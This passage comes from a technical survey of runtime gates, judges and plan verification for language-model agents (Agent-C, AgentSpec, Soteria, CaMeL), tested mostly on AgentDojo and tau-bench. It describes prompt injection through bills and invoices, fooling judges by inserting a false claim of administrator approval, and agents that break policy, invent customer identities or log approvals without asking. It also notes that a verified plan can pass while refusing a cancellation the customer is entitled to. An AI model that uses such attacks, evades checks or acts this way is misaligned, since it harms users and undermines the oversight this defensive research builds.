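Engineers don't know the frontier for a real judge, so they choose the threshold from examples. One method, conformal calibration, needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the judge is. Engineers collect n known violations, have the judge score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If they can tolerate a miss rate of δ, they set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)δ, rounded down.

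With 19 violations and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the position is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the gate blocks anything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring known violation. If the next violation comes from the same source as the other 19, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below all the others and getting through.

With 18 violations, the position rounds down to zero and the gate has to block everything. The guarantee is still true, since no violation gets through, but it is useless. Ray calls such a guarantee vacuous.

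For a run of up to H actions, the method divides the tolerated miss rate by H. A 5% limit over 20 actions allows a miss rate of 0.25% for each action, so engineers need at least 399 known violations to avoid blocking everything. They can avoid the division by calibrating on complete runs, but those runs have to resemble the ones in service. Either way, the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a threshold with a miss rate above the limit.

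Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that may read material containing hidden instructions. Ray used half of the examples for calibration. At a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the method blocked everything for all 23 judges. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted tasks. At 20%, it missed 14% of violations, though the true rate could have been 26%.

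This was a harsh test because the judges received only a short instruction, without the history that might explain it. On 60 hand-picked tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 10% target wrongly blocked only 3% of permitted calls. Newer models may do better than those Ray tested. But at the 5% target the gate blocked everything because there were too few known violations, a problem that a better judge can't fix.

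### Blocking changes what comes next

A gate's refusal can change what an agent proposes next, so a judge's scores on proposals from an agent without a gate may not apply to the system once a gate is added.

Ray analyzes a small model in which an agent gets one retry after a refusal. The retry has a 60% chance of being a violation if the gate blocked a high-scoring proposal, and a 2% chance if it blocked a low-scoring one. The judge gives the retry the same score either way, so only a gate that stores the first score can distinguish the two cases. With the chance of a violation limited to 5% per run, the best gate with a memory blocks an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

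Ray also put gates around a small language-model agent and ran it through 949 AgentDojo tasks with hidden instructions, once for each row below:

| Judge in the gate | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge had a stricter threshold, so these results don't show that it judges better. It stopped most attacks by blocking most calls. On the benchmark's office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the stricter gate still cut task completion from 26% to 16%.

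In a repeat of 389 of these runs, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. The other gate prevented 29 attacks, and 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that a refusal can push an agent onto a path where a different attack works. That is plausible, but some of the difference may be chance, because even without any gate, 45 attacks succeeded on these 389 tasks the first time and 38 the second.

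### False beliefs on purpose

Conformal calibration works only if the violations in service resemble those in the calibration set, and an attacker can make them differ. Ray inserted into the judges' input a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. With the threshold fixed, 8 of 11 judges then missed significantly more violations. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. Two Claude models missed slightly fewer, but the difference could be due to chance. Their result also covers just one inserted sentence, and a real attacker could try many.

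If an attack can raise the miss rate by up to η per action, the limit on unsafe runs over H actions rises from δ to δ + Hη. Over 20 actions, an increase of 2 percentage points per action could raise the limit from 5% to 45%. The attack doesn't affect the payment cap, because the gate calculates the total without reading the attacker's text.

An attacker can also target the agent itself through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material that a language-model agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may follow the instruction as if the user had written it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses an AgentDojo case in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well, and the agent makes two payments although its plan includes only one.

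A BDI agent's plan library is fixed, so the agent wouldn't acquire a new plan this way. But if a language model reads the bill and supplies the agent's beliefs, an attacker who wrote the bill can influence which guards are true, and so choose among the plans the engineers wrote.

An attacker can corrupt an agent's beliefs without giving it an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an assistant that stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the assistant can carry out exactly the steps the user asked for and still pay the wrong person.

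### Keeping commands apart from data

The CaMeL design prevents untrusted text from adding steps to an agent's plan. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a program. Another model reads emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs, but it has no tools and can't change the program. Ordinary code tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

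The programs use a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises this choice because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

This design resembles a BDI agent whose beliefs come from a learned model. The steps are fixed, but untrusted text can still affect which branch the program takes. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) uses a theorem prover to analyse whether each of 25 small example agents can leak more than a reference agent that has the same plan and gate but never obeys untrusted text.

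In one example, the plan asks a question of the model that has no tools, then sends an outsider either 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Neither number is secret, so both messages pass the policy check. But a hidden instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the outsider learns something about the notes from the number. CaMeL has a strict mode that is meant to prevent this, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

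Dongol also proves that a gate can prevent injected calls from revealing anything more to someone who sees only the agent's messages. The gate does this by withdrawing every tool that a hidden instruction could call, no later than the moment the agent first reads untrusted text, and never giving those tools back. The proof assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. Withdrawing tools severely limits the agent on many tasks, since an assistant that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it.

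SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, checks the complete plan before any tool runs. It assigns low trust to outside data, to anything a model derives from that data, and to every step in a branch that depends on such data. For example, a summary of an untrusted email is as untrusted as the email. If a tool requires more trust than its inputs have, SPA rejects the plan.

None of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against SPA with these checks, but the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 53% to 29%. The checks stopped about 53% of runs, usually because a plan passed outside data to a sensitive tool. Only four attacks succeeded with the trust checks turned off, so the fixed plan provided most of the protection on this benchmark. The checks should matter more against a false account number, because that attack works without changing the plan.

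SPA's strictness is hard to avoid. To pay a new bill, the assistant needs the account number from the bill, which is what an attacker would change. A list of allowed payees lets the system check the number exactly, but the assistant can't pay a new supplier until someone adds it to the list. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a more permissive approach, in which agents may process untrusted data and the system blocks only specific dangerous uses.

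Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a further problem, because trusted buttons and untrusted messages appear in the same image. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes a complete plan with branches, a separate vision model reports what is on the screen, and the system stops if a check of those reports indicates an attack. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the planner can see the trusted parts of the screen and may ask another model about the rest. The planner specifies the type of the answer but can't see its value. The agent may use that value only in low-consequence actions, such as scrolling or answering the user.

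### Adding error rates to the proof

If errors are accidental, engineers can include their probabilities in the verification, as the Liverpool group did for a radar that detects 90% of potential collisions. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) builds such probabilities into the agent's programming language. The programmer states how likely each perception is, how many reasoning cycles it usually takes to appear, and how much that number varies. Software then converts the agent and these numbers into a model for PRISM. If every plan has a different triggering condition, PRISM can calculate a single probability for a property. Otherwise it gives the lowest and highest probabilities across the choices the agent might make. The agent can also use the model at runtime to compare the likely results of its options.

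The programmer can make one perception depend on other beliefs, which is important for classifiers because their errors may be correlated. Suppose a car enters a junction only after a classifier reports it clear in three images in a row, and the classifier misses a pedestrian who is present in 1% of images. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all three is one in a million. If sun glare causes the errors and lasts for all three images, the chance is close to 1%, or about 10,000 times higher, even though the agent's program is the same. Like other failure rates measured on ordinary inputs, these figures are of little use against an attacker who chooses the images.

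### What must perception get right?

Engineers can also work backwards from the property they want. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an algorithm that uses a model of the rest of the system to calculate the weakest assumption about a perception network under which the whole system satisfies the property. "Weakest" means the assumption rules out no more behaviour than necessary. The assumption serves as a contract for the network, and a monitor can check the network's outputs against it while the system runs.

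Suppose an aircraft starts on the centre line of a taxiway and leaves the taxiway if it moves three positions to either side. When the network reports that the aircraft is to the left, the controller moves it one position to the right, and vice versa. The aircraft then stays on the taxiway as long as the numbers of "left" and "right" reports never differ by three. This condition is the network's contract, and the network may make many mistakes without breaking it. A monitor can count the reports without knowing the aircraft's true position, and stop the aircraft before the difference reaches three. But the contract assumes that the steering works as modelled, and a strong crosswind could push the aircraft off the taxiway while the difference stayed at zero.

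An assumption that the beliefs are true is harder to monitor. The monitor for the cruise control agent could detect that a driver had accelerated, contrary to the assumption in the verification, because the pedals provide a direct signal. No such signal shows that a classifier has missed a pedestrian. A monitor that could always recognise the missed pedestrian would be a better classifier, so the car should use it for the original decision.

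Monitors can still look for signs of an error, such as a disagreement between two sensors or a pedestrian who disappears from one image to the next. But a plausible false belief may leave no such sign. For example, an invoice with an attacker's account number can look exactly like a real one until someone compares the number with a record from another source.

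## How well do gates around language-model agents work in tests?

Authored gates have done well in the published tests. On simulated customer-service tasks, one prevented every violation of its rules and raised the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule. Gates that used a second language model as the judge did much worse. But most of the tests used small models, and some of the rules were weaker than the policies they were based on.

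### Customer-service tasks with a written policy

The usual test bed is τ-bench, a 2024 set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a camera. The agent can talk to the customer and call tools that read or change a database of orders or bookings, and it must follow a written policy. The retail policy, for example, requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else and allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

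τ-bench compares the database at the end of a run with the correct final state. This measures task success but not conformance, because an agent that changed the right order without verifying the user's identity would still produce that state. Researchers therefore also search the log of tool calls for violations.

The most useful measure is safe completion, the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and breaks no rule. Conformance alone is a poor measure because an agent that never calls a tool conforms perfectly. Reporting success and conformance rates separately can also mislead. If 60% of runs succeed and 60% conform, the share that do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

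### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response, much like a plan in a BDI agent. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send $100 to Bob, who could be the user's son or a new colleague with the same name. In plain words, the rule is:

```
WHEN  the agent is about to transfer money
IF    the recipient is not a family member
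THEN  ask the user to inspect the transfer
```

AgentSpec interrupts the agent before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. It finds the rules triggered by that event and runs their checks, which are ordinary functions that return true or false. If all of a rule's checks return true, AgentSpec carries out that rule's response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider. Having the model reconsider gives the weakest protection, because it may make another bad choice.

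Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, including a simulated household robot and a driving system. Without rules, the robot carried out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, up to 79% of the time, depending on the category. With rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The driving system with rules obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck.

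The results for an agent that writes code were more mixed. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the requested bug. The team inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one in six alarms was false.

The team wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks it then tested them against. The results are therefore good evidence that rules can stop dangers already described, but not that they will stop new ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 71% of the robot's risky tasks and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

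### Agent-C

Some rules depend on the order of events. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules while the model is generating its next tool call. One of their rules for the shop is roughly:

```
BEFORE   the agent reads the details of order X
REQUIRE  an earlier lookup that found a customer
         and that customer is the owner of order X
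```

Agent-C translates this into a logical formula. If call t reads the details of order X, there must be an earlier call s that looked up a customer and returned X's owner:

reads(t, X) ⇒ ∃s < t: (lookup(s) ∧ result(s) = owner(X))

In one task, a customer called Sofia Li gives an order number and asks to return a camera. Suppose the model starts by proposing a call that would read the order. Agent-C then works through these steps:

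1. It extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's output.
2. It fetches any facts the rules need from the database, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the log and combines the log with the rules in one formula.
4. It asks Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, whether any continuation of the log could satisfy all the rules.
5. If the solver finds that one could, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

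In this case no continuation can satisfy the rule, because it requires the lookup to come before the call. Agent-C discards the call, and the model has to identify the customer first.

The solver checks possible continuations because some rules require a later action, such as "after opening a file, close it". Opening the file is allowed, since the agent could still close it. But, as the theory of gates predicts, Agent-C can't make the model close it. If the model tries to finish while the file is open, the run ends in an error state.

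With an open-weight model, Agent-C can return to the start of the rejected call and choose different tokens. This requires probabilities that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the beginning. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, safe completion was 42.1% when Agent-C returned to the start of the call and 36.5% when it prompted again. Prompting again also discarded 257 tokens per request to the agent, compared with 18 for the other method.

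### Conformance and safe completion together

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench with three Qwen3 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For the Qwen3 models, they also tested AgentSpec, with rules they wrote from the same policies, and DynaGuard, a language model that reads the policy and judges each call. These are the results for the largest Qwen3 model they used, which has 32 billion parameters:

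| Gate | Retail: conformance | Retail: safe completion | Airline: conformance | Airline: safe completion | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 seconds |
| DynaGuard (model judge) | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 seconds |
| AgentSpec (authored rules) | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 seconds |
| Agent-C (authored rules) | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 seconds |

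Safe completion was higher with Agent-C than without a gate for all five models in both domains, even though a gate can only refuse actions. This is probably because many agents without a gate finished the task by a forbidden route, which doesn't count as safe completion, and some found a permitted route when the gate blocked the forbidden one.

The gains were much smaller for the stronger models. With Agent-C, safe completion for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. For GPT-5, it rose from 71.0% to 73.6% on retail tasks and from 38.0% to 42.8% on airline tasks. These models already followed the retail policy in more than 90% of runs, so the gate had fewer violations to turn into safe completions.

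The stronger model broke policy more often when the customer was dishonest. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to the wrong account. Without a gate, Sonnet 4.5 broke the policy in about 76% of runs and did everything the customer wanted in 29%, compared with 29% and 14% for the Qwen3 model in the table. Both models had the policy in their instructions. With Agent-C, neither broke any of the formal rules.

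Wang and colleagues report that tasks took 23% longer with AgentSpec than with no gate, although AgentSpec's own checks take milliseconds. Most of the extra time probably went on further attempts by the model after a refusal.

The comparison between AgentSpec and Agent-C is less reliable than the comparison with no gate, because the Agent-C team also wrote the AgentSpec rules. They argue that AgentSpec can't express conditions on the data behind the tools, such as who owns an order. But AgentSpec's checks can be any function a programmer writes, so different rules might have caught more violations.

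### What "100% conformance" means

The 100% figure is a measurement, but Kamath and colleagues also proved two results that support it. First, if the log can still satisfy the rules before a call that Agent-C allows, it can still satisfy them afterwards. Second, every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules, though this doesn't cover runs that end in the error state.

These theorems are about the algorithm, and they assume that the solver's answers are right and that nothing else changes the database between the check and the call. The tests found no violations in the logs, as the theorems imply. The measured 100% is therefore mainly evidence that the software implements the algorithm correctly. No theorem covers safe completion, which depends on the model.

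The theorems also apply only to the rules as formalised. The policy requires the customer's explicit approval before some changes, but the formal rule requires only an earlier call to action_confirmed, a tool the agent itself calls to record the approval. An agent that recorded an approval without asking would satisfy the rule. The identity rule has a similar gap. As printed, it requires a successful lookup but not that the customer supplied the email address, so an agent that guessed a real customer's address would pass.

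Translating a policy into rules can introduce further gaps. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the policy, and Qwen3-8B scored exactly the same on the ordinary retail tasks with these rules as with the hand-written ones. In one printed example, the hand-written rule lets the agent read a customer's details only if the earlier lookup returned that same customer, while Claude's rule requires only that the lookup found somebody. The paper describes both versions as correct, but unless another rule closes this gap, a correctly identified customer could obtain someone else's details under Claude's rule. A test with honest customers would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

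Bensalem and colleagues point out that Agent-C's result concerns compliance with a policy, not whether the agent's assumptions about the world are true. With Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 had 100% conformance on the airline tasks but still failed to complete 56% of them. τ-bench also makes it easy to ensure that every action passes through the gate, because the agent can't run its own code and can change the database only with the tools provided.

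### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. According to the survey by Dantas and colleagues, the paper reported that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks safely completed in most settings, because agents found other unsafe routes.

The gate in this study was a language model, not a set of authored rules. Sah and colleagues used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and in each run the same model planned, acted and judged its own proposals. When the judge rejected a call, it gave a reason and the agent tried again. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, though this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs. The table compares agents that had no judge with agents whose judge could read the policy:

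| Model and domain | Task success, no judge | Safe completion, no judge | Task success, with judge | Safe completion, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without the judge, so the judge can't have caused the low figures. But it barely helped, and with it an agent made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the language model and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call a "tax".

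They also conclude that agents recover badly from a refusal, and in one case put the recovery rate at 21%. But these agents rarely succeeded even without a refusal. Runs with no refusal and no tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with a refusal but no tool error, so the refusal itself seems to have made little difference to task success. More turns wouldn't have helped much either, since raising the limit from 15 to 80 increased GPT-OSS-20B's success on retail tasks by only 2 percentage points.

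Recovery did sometimes work as intended. In one airline task, the agent tried to change a booking before checking who the customer was. The judge rejected the call and explained why. The agent then asked for identification and completed the task safely.

The most striking violations involved invented identities. One customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and τ-bench counted the run as a success. That agent had no judge, so the example doesn't show that a refusal drives agents to invent identifiers. Ray's repeated runs with and without a gate are more direct evidence that a refusal can lead an agent to try another unsafe action.

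The 94% figure is also hard to interpret. It is the share of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals on retail tasks that the judge caught, yet according to a table in the same study, 93.7% of that model's retail runs contained invented or unsupported identifiers. The most likely explanation is that the judge didn't recognise most of these as violations. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that only reads text has trouble telling where an identifier came from. They propose instead a hand-authored check that would reject any identifier that doesn't appear in the session's earlier records, but they haven't tested it.

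Dantas and colleagues say that the finding rests on one study and needs independent replication. They cite four later studies as corroborating evidence, but found them in a search outside their review protocol. The Agent-C results suggest the opposite, at least for authored rules, but they come from the system's own developers. Neither Sah and colleagues nor Kamath and colleagues tested a model released in 2026. Newer models may break fewer rules and recover better from refusals, but Sonnet 4.5's results with dishonest customers are a reason not to assume that newer models can do without a gate.

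### Authored rules or a second model?

For rules about ownership, amounts and the order of actions, the evidence favours authored checks. DynaGuard raised the conformance of all three Qwen3 models, but on retail tasks it cut their safe completion below the level with no gate. In a single run it made both kinds of error, rejecting many of the agent's calls but letting the agent read and disclose an order before identifying the customer. It needed 81 gigabytes of graphics memory for the agent and judge together, compared with 70 for Agent-C. DynaGuard has only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge would probably do better.

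Part of the difference may come from using a fallible judge for rules that a program could check exactly. According to *Look Before You Leap* (2026), exact checks produce no false alarms, but a judge that reads the whole policy can make mistakes even about those rules.

Authored rules are weaker where the policy depends on what people mean. If a customer replies "I suppose so", no simple formula determines whether that counts as explicit approval. Agent-C's rule avoids the problem by relying on the agent's record of approval. A judge that read the conversation could check that record. Its errors would affect only that condition, and authored code would still enforce the others.

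## Can a model write the plans and a verifier check them?

A verifier can check a language model's plan if the model writes it in a small formal language. Before the agent calls any tool, the check can prove that the plan follows a set of rules. It can't prove that the model understood the request or that the rules are right.

A gate that examines one call at a time can refuse a bad call, but it has nothing to offer in its place. With a checked plan, the agent has a permitted route to return to. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, combine such a plan with a gate. Their system works in four steps:

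1. Once per domain, a language model drafts rules, tool contracts and sub-plans from the written policy and the tool descriptions. People then check and correct the rules and contracts.
2. For each request, a model writes a plan, usually by combining sub-plans.
3. Dafny, a program verifier, checks the plan. If the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.
4. A model carries out the plan while a gate, the SpecMonitor, checks each call.

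A contract states what must be true before a tool runs (its precondition) and what the tool guarantees afterwards (its postcondition). A sub-plan is a standard procedure, such as cancelling a reservation, with its own contract.

A plan consists of states joined by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and has a guard that tests the data collected so far. Every plan ends either in a state where the task is done or in one where the agent stops because it can't safely continue.

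### A cancellation plan with a missing check

Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the policy, the assistant may cancel within 24 hours of booking, but it must first verify that the customer hasn't already taken any of the flights. In He and colleagues' example, the plan is roughly:

```
LOOK UP    the reservation
WORK OUT   the hours since booking
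IF         24 or fewer
THEN       cancel the reservation and finish
ELSE       stop, because the policy does not permit it
```

The plan omits the check for flights already flown. The booking software wouldn't catch the mistake, because it carries out any cancellation it receives.

In logic, the rule is that if call t cancels reservation X, an earlier call s must have checked X and found no flown flights:

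cancels(t, X) ⇒ ∃s < t: (checks(s, X) ∧ result(s) = none flown)

To test this, Soteria adds a step counter and a call log to the plan, both of which exist only in the proof. Dafny must prove that the rule holds at every point where the plan can end. On the path that cancels the reservation, the log contains a cancellation but no earlier check, so the proof fails. Soteria then rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the model, before the agent has called any tool.

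The formula also determines which repairs are good enough:

| Repair | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check for flown flights after cancelling | Rejected | The check must come first |
| Check first, but ignore the answer | Rejected | The tool may report a flown flight |
| Check a different reservation first | Rejected | Both calls must concern the same reservation |
| Check first, and cancel only if no flight has been flown | Accepted | The rule holds on every path |

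### What Dafny has to prove

AJPF runs a BDI agent's program on each possible input in turn. Dafny instead treats a value such as the number of hours since booking as an unknown, and proves a condition for every number at once. At each state of the plan, Soteria works out what must be true by then from the guards and the postconditions of earlier calls. If we call this knowledge K, the main conditions are:

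| Question | What Dafny must show |
|---|---|
| Is each tool call allowed by the tool's contract? | K ∧ guard ⇒ precondition |
| Can the plan reach this state at all? | K is possible |
| Is there always a next step? | K ⇒ (guard₁ ∨ guard₂ ∨ …) |
| Does the plan follow the policy? | Every rule holds wherever the plan can end |

In the example, "24 or fewer" and "more than 24" cover every number of hours. If the model had written "fewer than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would have left the agent with no next step, and the plan would have failed the third condition.

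When a plan uses a sub-plan, the proof relies only on the sub-plan's contract, not on its inner steps. This is assume-guarantee reasoning again, and it keeps each proof small.

A plan can also leave a judgement to a language model, such as which flights to offer. In the printed example, the proof assumes that the model selects at least one flight and that every selected flight has enough seats. Soteria tests these two conditions when the model answers, but nothing checks whether the model chose the flights the customer would prefer.

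The proofs assume that the tools behave as their contracts describe, and Soteria accepts only plans without loops. Dafny may also fail to settle a condition within its 10-second limit per state. If eight retries don't produce a fully verified plan, Soteria uses the plan for which it could prove the most and warns the model about the unproved rules.

### When the model leaves the plan

The model that carries out the plan doesn't have to follow it. By default, Soteria presents the plan as a flowchart that gets shorter as results arrive. For example, once a tool reports that 26 hours have passed since booking, the flowchart drops the branch for recent bookings.

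Like Agent-C, the SpecMonitor blocks any call that would make the log of real calls break a rule, so limits on actions hold even if the plan is faulty or the model does not follow it. If a tool's output violates its contract, Soteria stops the run, because the proof relied on that contract.

A stricter mode permits only the calls that the plan allows next. If the customer also asks to look up reservation RES456, the strict mode blocks this harmless lookup because it isn't in the plan, while the default mode allows it because it breaks no rule. The strict mode is much closer to a BDI agent, whose plans determine what it does.

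### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which require many steps with files and other software. They compared it with an agent that had no gate and with three existing gates, including AgentSpec. Soteria had 100% conformance with all four models on all three benchmarks, while no alternative exceeded 93%.

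Safe completion rose by between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points over the best alternative for each model and benchmark:

| Model | Airline: best alternative → Soteria | Retail: best alternative → Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative → Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
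| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Opus's large gain on retail tasks came more from taking needed actions than from avoiding unsafe ones. Without a gate, it made the required type of change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it passed 23 tasks to a human. In one of those, it made 11 lookup calls and then handed over the customer instead of exchanging an item. With a plan that named the exchange as a step, it finished the task in 11 calls. Models with adjustable reasoning effort ran at a low setting, so models that reason for longer may gain less from an explicit plan.

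To separate the effects of the parts, the team added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Parts in use | GPT-5.4-mini: safe completion | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe completion | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verification added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| SpecMonitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

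Verification alone did little to prevent violations because the models often departed from their verified plans. The SpecMonitor made the most difference. No experiment paired it with an unverified plan, so these results can't show how much verification adds when the SpecMonitor is in use.

Sub-plans made GPT-5.4-mini much more likely to produce a fully verified plan. It succeeded within eight retries 65 of 68 times with them, compared with 38 of 60 times without them. It succeeded on its first attempt almost half the time with sub-plans and less than a quarter of the time without them. Most of the remaining errors with sub-plans were syntax errors, which are easier to correct than a plan that breaks the policy.

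The advantage over a gate alone is uncertain where the measured gain is smallest. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and three retries, safe completion averaged 50.8% with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Conformance was still higher with Soteria, at 100% compared with 91.2% for AgentSpec.

On Toolathlon, agents that followed the rules more closely sometimes completed fewer tasks. Without a gate, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks but broke a rule in most of them. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. Many of the violations were procedural, such as writing a file without first listing the folder, and some users would probably accept them to get more tasks completed.

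Soteria also writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. This raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Sub-plans and a BDI plan library

Soteria's sub-plans resemble the plans in a BDI agent's library, since both are reusable procedures with guards and steps. But in Soteria, a language model chooses the sub-plans and writes the plan that joins them.

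The main advantage over an ordinary gate is that Dafny can check the whole plan before the run. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't make an agent do this, but Dafny can prove that every path through the plan includes the read. The proof covers only the plan, because in the default mode the model can still stop early. The SpecMonitor would then detect the missing read only at the end. The tests found no violations of this rule, but the gate doesn't guarantee that result the way it guarantees the limits on individual calls.

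Soteria also gives the model some of a verified BDI agent's ability to recover. After a refusal, the model can consult the flowchart for another permitted step. But the satellite agent had hand-authored plans for each thruster failure, whereas Soteria's plan has an alternative only if the model wrote one, and otherwise the model has to improvise.

The progress checks rule out dead ends, and a plan without loops must finish if its tools do. But refusing the request also counts as finishing, so a plan can pass these checks if it looks up a reservation and then refuses to cancel it, even when the customer is entitled to a cancellation. Because Soteria bans loops, it also can't represent a duty with no end, such as the Executive's duty to keep checking for messages from air traffic control.

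No proof shows that the model interpreted the customer's request correctly. If the customer has two reservations and the model writes the wrong number into the plan, the plan can pass every check by the verifier and still cancel the wrong flight. The Executive avoided this problem because people gave it its mission in a form it could use directly. A Soteria user could check the plan, or at least the reservation number, before the agent carries it out.

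### BDI agents that acquire new plans

Researchers have also tried to give BDI agents plans that their programmers didn't write. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) note in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* that most BDI systems use plans fixed in advance. Such plans may stop working when the machine or its surroundings change.

*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to repair such plans. Its example is a Mars rover that collects a rock at one waypoint and analyses it at another. The agent stores each action's preconditions and expected effects. If driving between two waypoints repeatedly takes too much time or energy, the agent marks the action as unreliable. An automated planner then looks for a replacement, such as another route, and patches the plan. AJPF can check the patched plan before the rover uses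 it.

This position paper is the closest BDI counterpart to Soteria, but the team hadn't implemented the design. If no existing action works, the agent would learn a new one, which is harder to justify because the learning algorithm can't be verified. Stringer and colleagues warn that the approach may be unsuitable where learning from failure is dangerous, as with drones, and that a controlled stop may be safer.

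They also leave open when a repair requires a new check of the whole agent. If a replacement has the same contract as the original, proofs that rely only on the contract still hold, and engineers need to check only the replacement, but properties about what happens during the action would still need a new proof. The length of the check also matters, because a stationary rover could wait for one as long as the Executive's two hours, but an aircraft in flight couldn't.

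*astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) connects language models to ASTRA, a BDI programming language, but doesn't verify the results. In one example, the agent uses its beliefs to describe some blocks on a table and asks a model for a list of moves to build a tower. Hand-authored ASTRA plans then carry out the moves. The model produced moves that built the tower a, b, c, but when asked for b, a, d, it returned a plan much like the earlier one. A simple program could have caught the error by simulating the moves and comparing the resulting tower with the request.

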